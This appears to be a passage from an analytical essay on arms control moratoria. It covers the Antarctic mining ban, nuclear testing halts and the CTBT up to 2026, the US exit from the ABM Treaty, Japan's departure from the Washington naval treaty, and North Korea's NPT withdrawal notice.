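The main challenge to compliance comes from the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, a survey ship owned by Rosgeo, Russia's state mineral explorer. It has carried out seismic surveys of the Southern Ocean seabed for oil and gas, often sailing via Cape Town. Daily Maverick (2023) reported that Rosgeo never stopped surveying after the ban took effect.

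Russia and South Africa say the surveys are lawful scientific research. The Democratic Alliance, a party in South Africa's governing coalition, says they are exploration for future extraction and therefore breach the protocol. The United States has imposed energy sanctions on the ship and told Daily Maverick that the sanctions were meant to constrain future energy and mining projects abroad. This suggests the US government thinks the voyages are not purely scientific, although sanctions are not a legal finding about the protocol.

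The protocol does not define scientific research. The same seismic data can help a geologist reconstruct the continent's history and an oil company decide where to drill, so the method alone doesn't show whether a survey is research or prospecting. Better evidence would be whether Russia publishes the data and who uses it. The problem resembles Japan's research whaling, except that Russia has not extracted anything. At most, the surveys shorten the time Russia would need to begin extraction, which would remain long.

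Any party to a dispute over the meaning of Article 7 can take it to the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal if consultations do not resolve it within twelve months. Which body hears the case depends on what the two sides have accepted, and a state that has made no choice is treated as having accepted the tribunal. No government appears to have brought such a case against Russia.

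### The reaffirmations of 2016 and 2023

In 2016, the Consultative Parties unanimously adopted a resolution declaring their "firm commitment to retain and continue to implement" the ban. The United States initiated the resolution, according to Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic* (2016). The United States also led a second reaffirmation in Helsinki in 2023. Three-quarters of the Consultative Parties co-sponsored the working paper for it, and all of them supported the resolution. A separate declaration at that meeting specified that extracting fossil fuels remained prohibited.

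Neither resolution added a legal obligation or changed Article 25, and a government with no plans to mine gives up nothing by supporting one. The second is more impressive for its timing, since it passed little more than a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and both countries are Consultative Parties. At the same meeting, the parties could not agree on whether to admit Belarus or Canada as Consultative Parties. By then the United States, which had fought for the right to leave the ban, was leading its defence.

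### What consensus protects

The dispute over new members has continued. Ferrada's *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* traces it to applications from Belarus in 2019 and Canada in 2021. Belarus's support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine made its admission politically difficult, particularly because Ukraine could block it. Russia and China questioned whether Canada did enough research in Antarctica, and opposition to one application strengthened opposition to the other. Neither application succeeded in 2025. At Hiroshima in May 2026, Japan asked the parties to judge each application on its merits, but they again admitted no new members, and Türkiye's application also failed.

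The same consensus rule protects the mining ban, because until 2048 a single objection is enough to preserve it, even if the parties are on bad terms. But consensus protects whatever rule already applies, and for krill that rule permits fishing within existing limits. States that want new marine reserves have failed to get them for ten consecutive years, according to Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*.

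Consensus also makes the ban hard to strengthen. The researchers Alan Hemmings and Patrick Flamm have proposed that the Consultative Parties adopt a binding measure permanently prohibiting oil and gas extraction, without waiting for 2048. Any of these governments that wanted to keep the option of extraction could block the measure. Russia could also block a collective finding that its surveys break the rules.

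Even agreements that pass can take decades to become law. In 2005, the Consultative Parties completed an annex on liability for environmental emergencies, and in 2023 they were still trying to bring it into force. A mining regime would have to settle liability, licensing and the interests of states with rival territorial claims. If the parties ever wanted to lift the ban, agreeing on what would replace it could delay them more than the vote.

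The Antarctic Treaty system can still change when the stakes are lower. Walters (2026) reports in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* that after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea pushed for more openness, the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting came out within a month.

The deadlock over membership could nevertheless weaken the ban indirectly. A state must join the protocol, and so accept the mining ban, before it can become a Consultative Party and get a vote. The prospect of a vote has been a reason to join, but that reason weakens if states that have accepted the ban and paid for research programmes wait years without getting a vote.

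## Two moratoria on nuclear testing

The nuclear powers have halted nuclear testing twice, both times without a comprehensive treaty in force. Governments banned mining in Antarctica before anyone had done it, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had set off nearly 300 nuclear explosions by the end of 1958, when they first stopped testing. That halt broke down in less than three years. The same three countries, along with France and China, stopped between 1990 and 1996, and none of them is confirmed to have tested since. Both halts involved the same activity and most of the same states, so we can compare them more closely than most cases in arms control.

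### The moratorium of 1958

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and concluded that an international control system could detect nuclear tests. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), President Eisenhower offered to stop US tests for a year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. He would renew the suspension yearly under an eventual agreement, but only if inspections were working and other arms control talks were progressing.

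Both sides hurried to finish their tests before the talks opened on 31 October. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, counts 116 tests in 1958, more than twice as many as in 1957.

The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October 1958, but the Soviet Union kept testing into November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that this freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would hold off "for the time being". The Soviet tests then ceased, and nobody tested in 1959. The moratorium survived a breach in its first week because the United States and Britain chose not to resume testing in response.

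The talks stalled over underground tests. The experts had relied largely on a single explosion to judge how well their system could detect such tests, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, a record of a discussion among US officials in late 1959. The Soviet government opposed on-site inspections, partly because spies might discover that it had exaggerated its arsenal, according to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface Nuclear Testing Moves Underground* (2023). Coe and Vaynman's theory describes this problem, in which inspections reveal more than is safe for the inspected state.

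Meanwhile, some American politicians wanted to resume testing. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported that around the moratorium's first anniversary, Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, called for new underground tests. On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the moratorium would expire in two days. The United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would announce any resumption in advance.

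The United States did not resume testing when the moratorium formally expired, and the halt lasted another twenty months. It rested only on the US promise to give warning before testing and on each side's expectation that if it tested, the other would too.

France had never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and tested twice more that year. None of the other three powers responded with a test, so a newcomer's tests were not enough to end the moratorium.

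### The Soviet resumption

On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so the next day. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, blamed Western threats of war over his proposed peace treaty with Germany, according to *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. But President Kennedy later said that the Soviet Union had been secretly preparing to test for many months. If so, that summer's crisis over Germany can hardly be the whole explanation. Burr and Montford (2003), who edited declassified documents on the subject, attribute the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides.

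The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in two months, including one of 58 megatons, the largest nuclear explosion ever. Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place on 15 September. He had offered an agreement to end all tests that produced fallout, and in his statement on resuming underground tests he left the offer open until 9 September, when Khrushchev rejected it.

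The United States took much longer to resume testing in the atmosphere. Kennedy announced on 2 November that preparations were under way, but the tests began only in late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed.

| Tests by | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 | 0 |
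| Britain | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| France | – | – | – | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All four | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 | 50 |

According to the Arms Control Association's figures, there were about 74 nuclear tests a year on average from 1958 to 1962, more than in 1957, even though that period includes the whole moratorium. The arms race might have pushed the numbers up anyway, but the moratorium seems to have moved many tests to other years rather than prevented them.

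### From the moratorium to the partial ban of 1963

In a March 1962 address (*Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962), Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected the idea of keeping the United States ready to test at short notice. He argued that top scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never happen, and that large laboratories could not stand by until another country broke an agreement.

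The second argument fits the events of 1961 better than the first. Inspections can catch secret explosions, but the Soviet Union had announced its tests in advance. It had hidden its preparations, which the moratorium did not forbid. The United States needed more warning, or a way to catch up faster.

By January 1963 Kennedy had apparently changed his mind about readiness. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963), he postponed some tests during test ban talks but said the United States was staying ready to resume at any time. He again ruled out an indefinite moratorium.

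On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It allowed underground tests, which had been the obstacle to an agreement since 1958.

The treaty also requires three months' notice of withdrawal, whereas the Soviet Union gave one day's warning in 1961. That is an improvement, but it is only about half the time between Kennedy's announcement of preparations in November 1961 and the resumption of US atmospheric tests the following April.

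The partial ban of 1963 covered much the same tests as Kennedy's rejected offer of September 1961. One difference by 1963 was that both sides had just completed enormous test series, so they had less to lose from a ban. They also kept testing underground, and the world total in 1964 was 60 tests, more than in 1957. The partial ban reduced fallout, but it did little to slow the development of weapons.

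### The halts of the 1990s

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, according to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*. France paused in 1992, resumed in September 1995 and carried out six more tests in the Pacific before stopping for good in January 1996. China last tested in July 1996.

Diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating a complete ban since January 1994. Hall (2026) writes in *30 years later* that demands by France and China for a final round of tests strained the talks. Both countries finished the tests they wanted before signing the treaty, as the other powers had done before the moratorium of 1958 and the partial ban of 1963.

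### A treaty that 44 states must ratify

The Geneva conference required consensus and failed to reach it, so supporters took the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) to the UN General Assembly. The assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its negotiators understood this to cover any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, a standard known as zero yield.

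The treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have all ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. By September 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, Russia has revoked its ratification, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

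Any one of the nine can therefore keep the treaty from entering into force. If the rule had required only three-quarters of the 44 to ratify, the treaty would be in force now, because 33 ratifications would have been enough and there are 35. But it would not fully bind the United States, Russia or China, which matter most. The negotiators chose a rule that protected each important state from being bound without the others, but under that rule the treaty may never enter into force.

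Ratification in the United States needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and in 1999 the treaty fell well short. Opponents argued that it would make US weapons harder to modernise and that other countries could cheat undetected. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification but never had the votes, and no president has asked the Senate to vote again.

In November 2023, President Putin signed a law revoking Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russian officials said they wanted parity with the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Russia remains a signatory. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, notes that Russia continued to promise not to test as long as the United States didn't.

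Signing a treaty obliges a state not to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. In 2016 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly stated that a nuclear test would defeat the purpose of the CTBT (Arms Control Association, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, 2026). But the obligation ends once a signatory makes clear that it does not intend to join, so a government could probably free itself with a single announcement. If the treaty were in force, a government would have to give six months' notice before withdrawing.

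### Tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea

India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. Neither has tested since. North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested six times between 2006 and September 2017. That makes ten tests in the thirty years since the CTBT opened for signature, compared with an average of about 40 a year over the previous five decades.

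None of the five older nuclear powers resumed testing in response, just as France's tests in 1960 did not end the earlier moratorium. Pakistan, however, tested within weeks of its rival India. A test by an outsider seems to threaten a moratorium mainly when it changes the balance between rivals, and North Korea's small arsenal did not change the balance between the United States and Russia.

### Why the current moratorium has lasted

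Governments no longer need explosions to check that their existing weapons work. American laboratories run computer simulations, examine ageing components, and conduct subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to Rusten, the US secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that explosive testing need not resume. Russia relies on similar methods. In 1958, by contrast, the nuclear powers were still developing their basic designs, and Kennedy complained in 1962 that theory and laboratory work could take them no further.

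These substitutes also solve the staffing problem that Kennedy described by giving scientists real work while explosive testing is halted. But they make testing easier to resume, much as Japan's research hunts kept its whaling crews at work. The United States, Russia and China all maintain programmes for returning to explosive testing. US planners have estimated that a simple underground test would take some months to prepare and a fully instrumented one two years or more. The simple test might serve as a political signal, but scientists would learn less from it.

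The countries that have tested most would gain least from a new round of tests. The United States has carried out 1,032 tests, the Soviet Union 715, and China only 45. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that experts agreed other countries would follow a US test and use the chance to catch up. Rusten thinks China would probably gain the most but is extremely unlikely to test first while the United States and Russia hold back, because a Chinese test would free them to test too and would damage China's reputation.

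Monitoring is much better than it was in 1958. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a network that detects vibrations in the ground, sea and air and samples the air for radioactive material. Although the treaty isn't in force, 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities were operating in February 2026, and it could identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026). That is roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

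A country could try to hide a test by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which estimated that a cavity in rock could reduce an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-ton test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons, which the global network could miss. At a known test site, however, instruments may detect explosions of only a few tons, because scientists can compare a signal with records of earlier explosions.

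Tests small enough to hide are also less useful. According to the National Academies, explosions under 100 tons can help with safety and with simple low-yield bombs, while those between 100 and 1,000 tons can help improve more advanced designs. In the repeated-game model, slow detection matters most when a cheater gains a lot before being caught. Since the tests that are hardest to detect bring the smallest gains, the agreement can last even with fairly weak monitoring of the smallest tests.

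Finally, Russia has promised to test only if the United States or another power does so first, and the United States and China have each called on the others to show restraint. A government considering an open test can therefore expect its rivals to follow. But such a promise deters testing only if the governments agree on whether someone has already tested. A government that believes, or pretends to believe, that a rival is testing in secret can present its own test as a response.

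### The threats of 2025 and 2026

On 29 October 2025, shortly after Russia announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, President Trump posted an instruction to begin testing US nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The meaning was unclear. He addressed the order to the Department of War, but the Department of Energy is responsible for explosive tests. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Russian trials involved delivery systems, which the United States also tests regularly. Within days, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions.

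Putin nevertheless ordered his officials to prepare options for resuming tests. His spokesman said that Russia would keep its moratorium unless the United States tested. That autumn, the United States voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the CTBT. The resolution passed by 168 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. In explaining its vote, the United States said it was "not currently pursuing" ratification, but did not say that it would never join.

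In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling to hide its tests. Another US official later cited a seismic event of magnitude 2.75, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. The United States had also accused Russia of very small tests in earlier compliance reports. Both countries deny testing, and China accused the United States of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests.

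The seismic evidence is inconclusive. The CTBTO found two very small events twelve seconds apart, far below the level at which it can identify a nuclear test, and said that this data alone could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the US allegation.

The CTBT allows short-notice inspections in such cases only once it is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed one in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). China and its accuser are both among the states that still have to ratify the treaty before an inspection could resolve their dispute.

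No confirmed nuclear explosion has followed Trump's instruction. In September 2026, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball said the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year, though he believed it was still exploring its options (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026). On 30 September the United States set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, described it as a chemical explosion to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connected the explosion to the accusation against China.

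Mutual visits may reduce the suspicion even if the treaty is not ratified. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, to confirm that no chain reaction took place. By October 2026 the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). RT's *Ульянов* (2026) reported that in mid-November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, repeated that Russia would respond if the United States or others tested.

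### A strong norm or cheap restraint

Kimball calls the CTBT one of the most successful agreements of the nuclear age. It has never entered into force, yet only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century. India and Pakistan stopped after a few days of testing, although they had not signed the treaty. Even governments that threaten to test say they would do so only in response to another country, which suggests that they expect testing first to hurt them politically.

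But the pattern of who stopped and when also suggests that the countries that stopped gave up little by doing so. The United States and Russia had data from hundreds of tests and could afford simulations. France and China stopped only after a last series of tests. North Korea needed tests to build a working arsenal, and it carried them out despite condemnation and sanctions. A norm strong enough to stop a government that badly wanted to test should have stopped North Korea more easily than a superpower.

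I think the United States and Russia have refrained from testing mainly because they lose little by it. This explains China's restraint less well, because China has comparatively little test data and is rapidly expanding its arsenal. If China has not tested since 1996, it has probably given up something of value. If the US accusation is true, China broke its promise, but it still had to keep its tests small and hidden, so it went without larger tests that would have taught it more.

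The moratorium would be hardest to keep if the United States had a technical reason to resume testing, which it has lacked since 1996. For thirty years, the American laboratories have told their government that it does not need to explode a weapon. The United States would have such a reason if the laboratories found a serious fault that simulations could not resolve, or if the government wanted a warhead too novel to trust without a test.

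## Lawful withdrawals from naval, missile defence and non-proliferation treaties

A government would not have to leave any treaty in force to resume underground nuclear testing. But Japan, the United States and North Korea had to withdraw from treaties before they could lawfully build what they wanted, and each gave notice. The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is the best documented of the three, and experts still disagree about its effects.

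### What the ABM Treaty limited

In the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that limiting missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. The treaty rested on the theory that if one superpower built a defence that could stop most incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through it, and the first would then improve its defence.

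The treaty barred both sides from defending their whole territory. Each could at first protect two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose to protect silos in North Dakota but ran that site only from October 1975 to February 1976, when Congress stopped funding it (Dodge, 2020, *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming*).

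The parties also agreed not to develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They could still do research and build defences against shorter-range missiles. Boese explains in *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty* that research was allowed because neither government could check what the other did in private. Each side monitored the other with satellites and other national means, without inspectors.

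As the repeated-game account predicts for large, visible weapons, the treaty did not end through secret cheating. The best-known violation was a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which was too big to hide. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, but the treaty survived.

It is less clear that limiting defences held back offensive weapons. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 15,000 nuclear weapons in 1972 to more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s, while the American stockpile fell from about 28,000. Dodge concludes that the treaty's supporters had misunderstood the arms race. These totals include thousands of short-range weapons that the treaty had little to do with, and nobody knows how many missiles the Soviet Union would have built if the United States had been defended against them. But the Soviet build-up continued after the treaty, although some supporters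 had predicted that it would stop.

### The notice of December 2001

The administration of George W. Bush first tried to end the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty jointly with Russia. According to the Arms Control Association, defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that officials had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a basis on which both countries could withdraw. President Putin refused, and the United States withdrew alone. Putin said Russia had been ready to modify the treaty, but that the United States would only discuss how to leave it.

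The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. Article XV required it to give six months' notice and to state the extraordinary events that had jeopardised its supreme interests. In the diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. It cited states and other groups that had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and states that were developing long-range missiles. It concluded that it had to develop, test and deploy defences for its territory, forces abroad and allies.

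Most of these events were gradual. The note dated the spread of weapons to the whole period since 1972, and the Soviet Union had dissolved ten years before the note. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were sudden, but the attackers used airliners, not missiles. According to *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002), Senator Jack Reed argued that terrorists were more likely to use planes and ships than long-range missiles, and that the defences the treaty would have blocked were still years away. Russia never challenged the legality of the decision to withdraw.

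Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to overcome missile defences. In the same statement, he called for a new agreement to cut each side's arsenal to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads (Lavrov, 2001, *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*).

### The Moscow Treaty and the end of START II

Russia had earlier threatened a much stronger response. Its officials warned that more than 30 other security agreements could collapse, and raised the possibility of new intermediate-range missiles or several warheads on each long-range missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense*.

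The two governments instead signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended. Each agreed to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. Bush had meant to make the American cuts without a treaty and agreed to one only because Russia insisted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). He had already promised the same numbers on the day he gave notice of withdrawal, so the treaty formalised cuts that the United States was planning anyway. The Acronym Institute reported criticism that the treaty had no means of verification, required neither side to destroy anything, and allowed large reserves that could quickly return to service.

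The US withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have limited each side to 3,000 to 3,500 long-range warheads. The Russian parliament had approved START II in 2000 through a law that listed a US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for leaving, as quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000).

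Russia gave up little with that response, because START II had never entered into force. The United States had not ratified a set of 1997 agreements that Russia treated as part of the same bargain. In *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, Boese (2002) called the announcement more symbolic than substantive, since the Moscow Treaty had a lower ceiling. This is fair as to the numerical limits. But START II, unlike the Moscow Treaty, would also have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which are tempting targets for a first strike.

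Other governments were calm too. An expert who had predicted an international storm of protest conceded in a Carnegie Endowment (2002) commentary that the world had gone on "without a hiccup". Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said there was no need to retaliate because the American defence system existed only in "virtual space", according to Bellona (2002).

### Whether a president may leave alone

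The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, but it has no provision for leaving one. President Bush did not ask Congress to approve withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. On 6 June 2002, Representative Dennis Kucinich offered a resolution urging him to do so. The Speaker ruled that the House could not consider it at that time, and members voted 254 to 169 to set aside an appeal against the ruling.

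Kucinich and 31 colleagues sued on 11 June, nearly six months after the notice and two days before it took effect. They argued that the Constitution makes treaties, like statutes, the supreme law of the land, so a president can no more cancel a treaty alone than repeal a law. Judge Bates dismissed the case, *Kucinich v. Bush*, that December without deciding whether they were right. He held that the plaintiffs had suffered no personal injury that would entitle them to sue, and that the question was a political one that courts could not resolve. The Arms Control Association reported that the plaintiffs decided not to appeal.

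The judge relied partly on *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 case about President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss that case, but no majority agreed on why. Four justices thought the question was political. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought it was too early to rule because Congress had not formally objected. He wrote that if Congress ever did object, the court would have to decide the question.

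In the nineteenth century Congress often authorised or instructed presidents to end treaties, and presidents began to act alone only around 1900, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). In 2020 the US Department of Justice argued that Congress could not even impose a waiting period. Congress had required 120 days' warning before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, and the administration ignored the requirement.

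In 2023 Congress for the first time prohibited a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. Leaving NATO now requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law may soon matter, since President Trump said in April 2026 that he was "absolutely" considering leaving, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). But to enforce the law, someone would have to persuade a court to hear the case. Several participants in a legal exercise described in Brookings' *Envisioning the legal fight over NATO withdrawal* doubted that a president would treat even the law's 180-day notice requirement as binding.

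A similar rule might have saved the ABM Treaty, at least for a while. Bush's party did not control the Senate in June 2002, and he would have struggled to get two-thirds of senators to agree to withdraw. Such a rule makes a treaty last longer without changing its text, but other governments cannot count on it because the country that made the rule can repeal it.

### What the United States built

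Two days after the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, the head of the Pentagon's missile defence agency attended a groundbreaking ceremony for interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska. Preparatory work there had begun the year before. The site would have been legal under the treaty if the Pentagon had used it only for tests. But in an article reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002), Deputy Defence Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote that the silos could also protect the country in an emergency.

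In December 2002 Bush announced plans for ten ground-based interceptors in 2004, six in Alaska and four in California, and ten more in Alaska in 2005. The plan also included up to 20 sea-based interceptors against shorter-range missiles. Boese judged that almost all of this might have been legal under the treaty, except the ten interceptors due in 2005. A year after leaving, the United States was unable to use all the freedom it had gained. The head of the missile defence agency said that Bush had "taken our excuses away".

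By 2020 there were 44 ground-based interceptors, and the system had hit its target in 11 of 19 tests, according to *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Acton, 2021). No test involved more than one long-range missile at a time, or a target as fast as a North Korean missile that could reach the mainland United States. *Did abandoning the ABM Treaty make America safer?* (Farabaugh and Holmes, 2019) cites an official estimate of $142 billion for all missile defence since the withdrawal, including $67 billion for the ground-based system. The ground-based figure comes to about $1.5 billion per interceptor.

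Acton argues that the United States could have stayed in the treaty and placed 100 interceptors in North Dakota, which would have worked about as well. But although Article III allowed interceptors around missile silos, Article I forbade a defence of the national territory, which was what Bush wanted, so the United States would probably have needed an amendment. Putin said he was open to changing the treaty, but the two governments never found out whether they could agree on an amendment.

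### Did leaving cause an arms race?

Acton says it did. In 2018 Putin unveiled an intercontinental hypersonic glider, which manoeuvres in the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. He presented them as a response to the end of the ABM Treaty. China has put several warheads on some of its long-range missiles, and in 2021 it twice tested a weapon that partly orbits the Earth before releasing a glider.

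Acton's best evidence on Russia is that it first tested its glider in about 2004, long before Putin gave a speech about it. But that was only about two years after the United States left the treaty, which is very little time to design and fly such a weapon, so the work had probably started before the withdrawal. Soviet engineers were developing gliders in the 1980s, when President Reagan was promoting a vast missile defence programme. The glider looks like a response to American missile defence in general, and the withdrawal may have made that response more urgent.

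Dodge says it did not. In her view, the treaty no longer served its purpose once North Korea and Iran were developing long-range missiles, and critics had been wrong about Russia's reaction. Putin said the decision was no threat, and he and Bush soon agreed on cuts. Russia complained loudly only later, she says, when it suited its leaders. *The Washington Times* published a piece making the same point on the tenth anniversary of the withdrawal, in which a contributor wrote that "the sky didn't fall" (The Washington Times (2012)).

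Her evidence is good for 2002 but weak for later years. Russia's defence minister said at the time that Russia was calm because the defences did not yet exist. A government that gives this reason may well behave differently once they do. Boese found no sign of an arms race in 2003 but warned that it was too early to tell. Russian leaders also had motives for what they said, since they wanted better relations with Washington in 2001 and wanted to blame it by 2018.

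The interceptors themselves are a small threat to Russia. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, 44 interceptors could engage eleven of the roughly 2,000 warheads that the Moscow Treaty let Russia deploy. China had more reason to worry, because in 2002 only about twenty of its missiles could reach the mainland United States. But China never belonged to the ABM Treaty, and it has since grown much richer and has other reasons to expand its arsenal.

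The withdrawal probably mattered more because it removed the limit on what the United States might build later. Governments expect new missiles to serve for decades, so they plan for future defences. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome. The ABM Treaty would have forbidden a national shield and any interceptors in space. Leaving in 2002 seemed to have few consequences partly because the United States had not yet tried to do much that the treaty prohibited.

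### Japan and the Washington naval treaty

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, and Japan 315,000 tons, or 60% as much. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and after that any party could end it for all five on two years' notice, without giving a reason.

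At talks in London in 1934, Japan demanded naval equality with Britain and the United States and did not get it. On 29 December it gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it at the earliest date allowed. Japan walked out of another naval conference in January 1936. That March, Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty that kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships but let them exceed it if a country outside the treaty did.

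The old treaty lapsed on 31 December 1936, and Britain began two battleships the next day. In November 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old limit. Japan kept the ship's size secret and refused to tell the other three powers what it was building. In 1938 they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons, still far less than the *Yamato*. The ship entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice.

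Leaving did not even help Japan catch up with the United States, which was much richer and had also been restrained by the treaty. By the end of the Second World War the United States had completed ten new battleships and Japan two. In the repeated game, Japan's payoff was lower after the agreement than under it, although the naval officers who wanted to leave evidently believed otherwise.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

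North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. It did not let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1992, when they found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency demanded access to two more sites. On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving the treaty.

The notice period left time for negotiation, as its drafters presumably hoped. The United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

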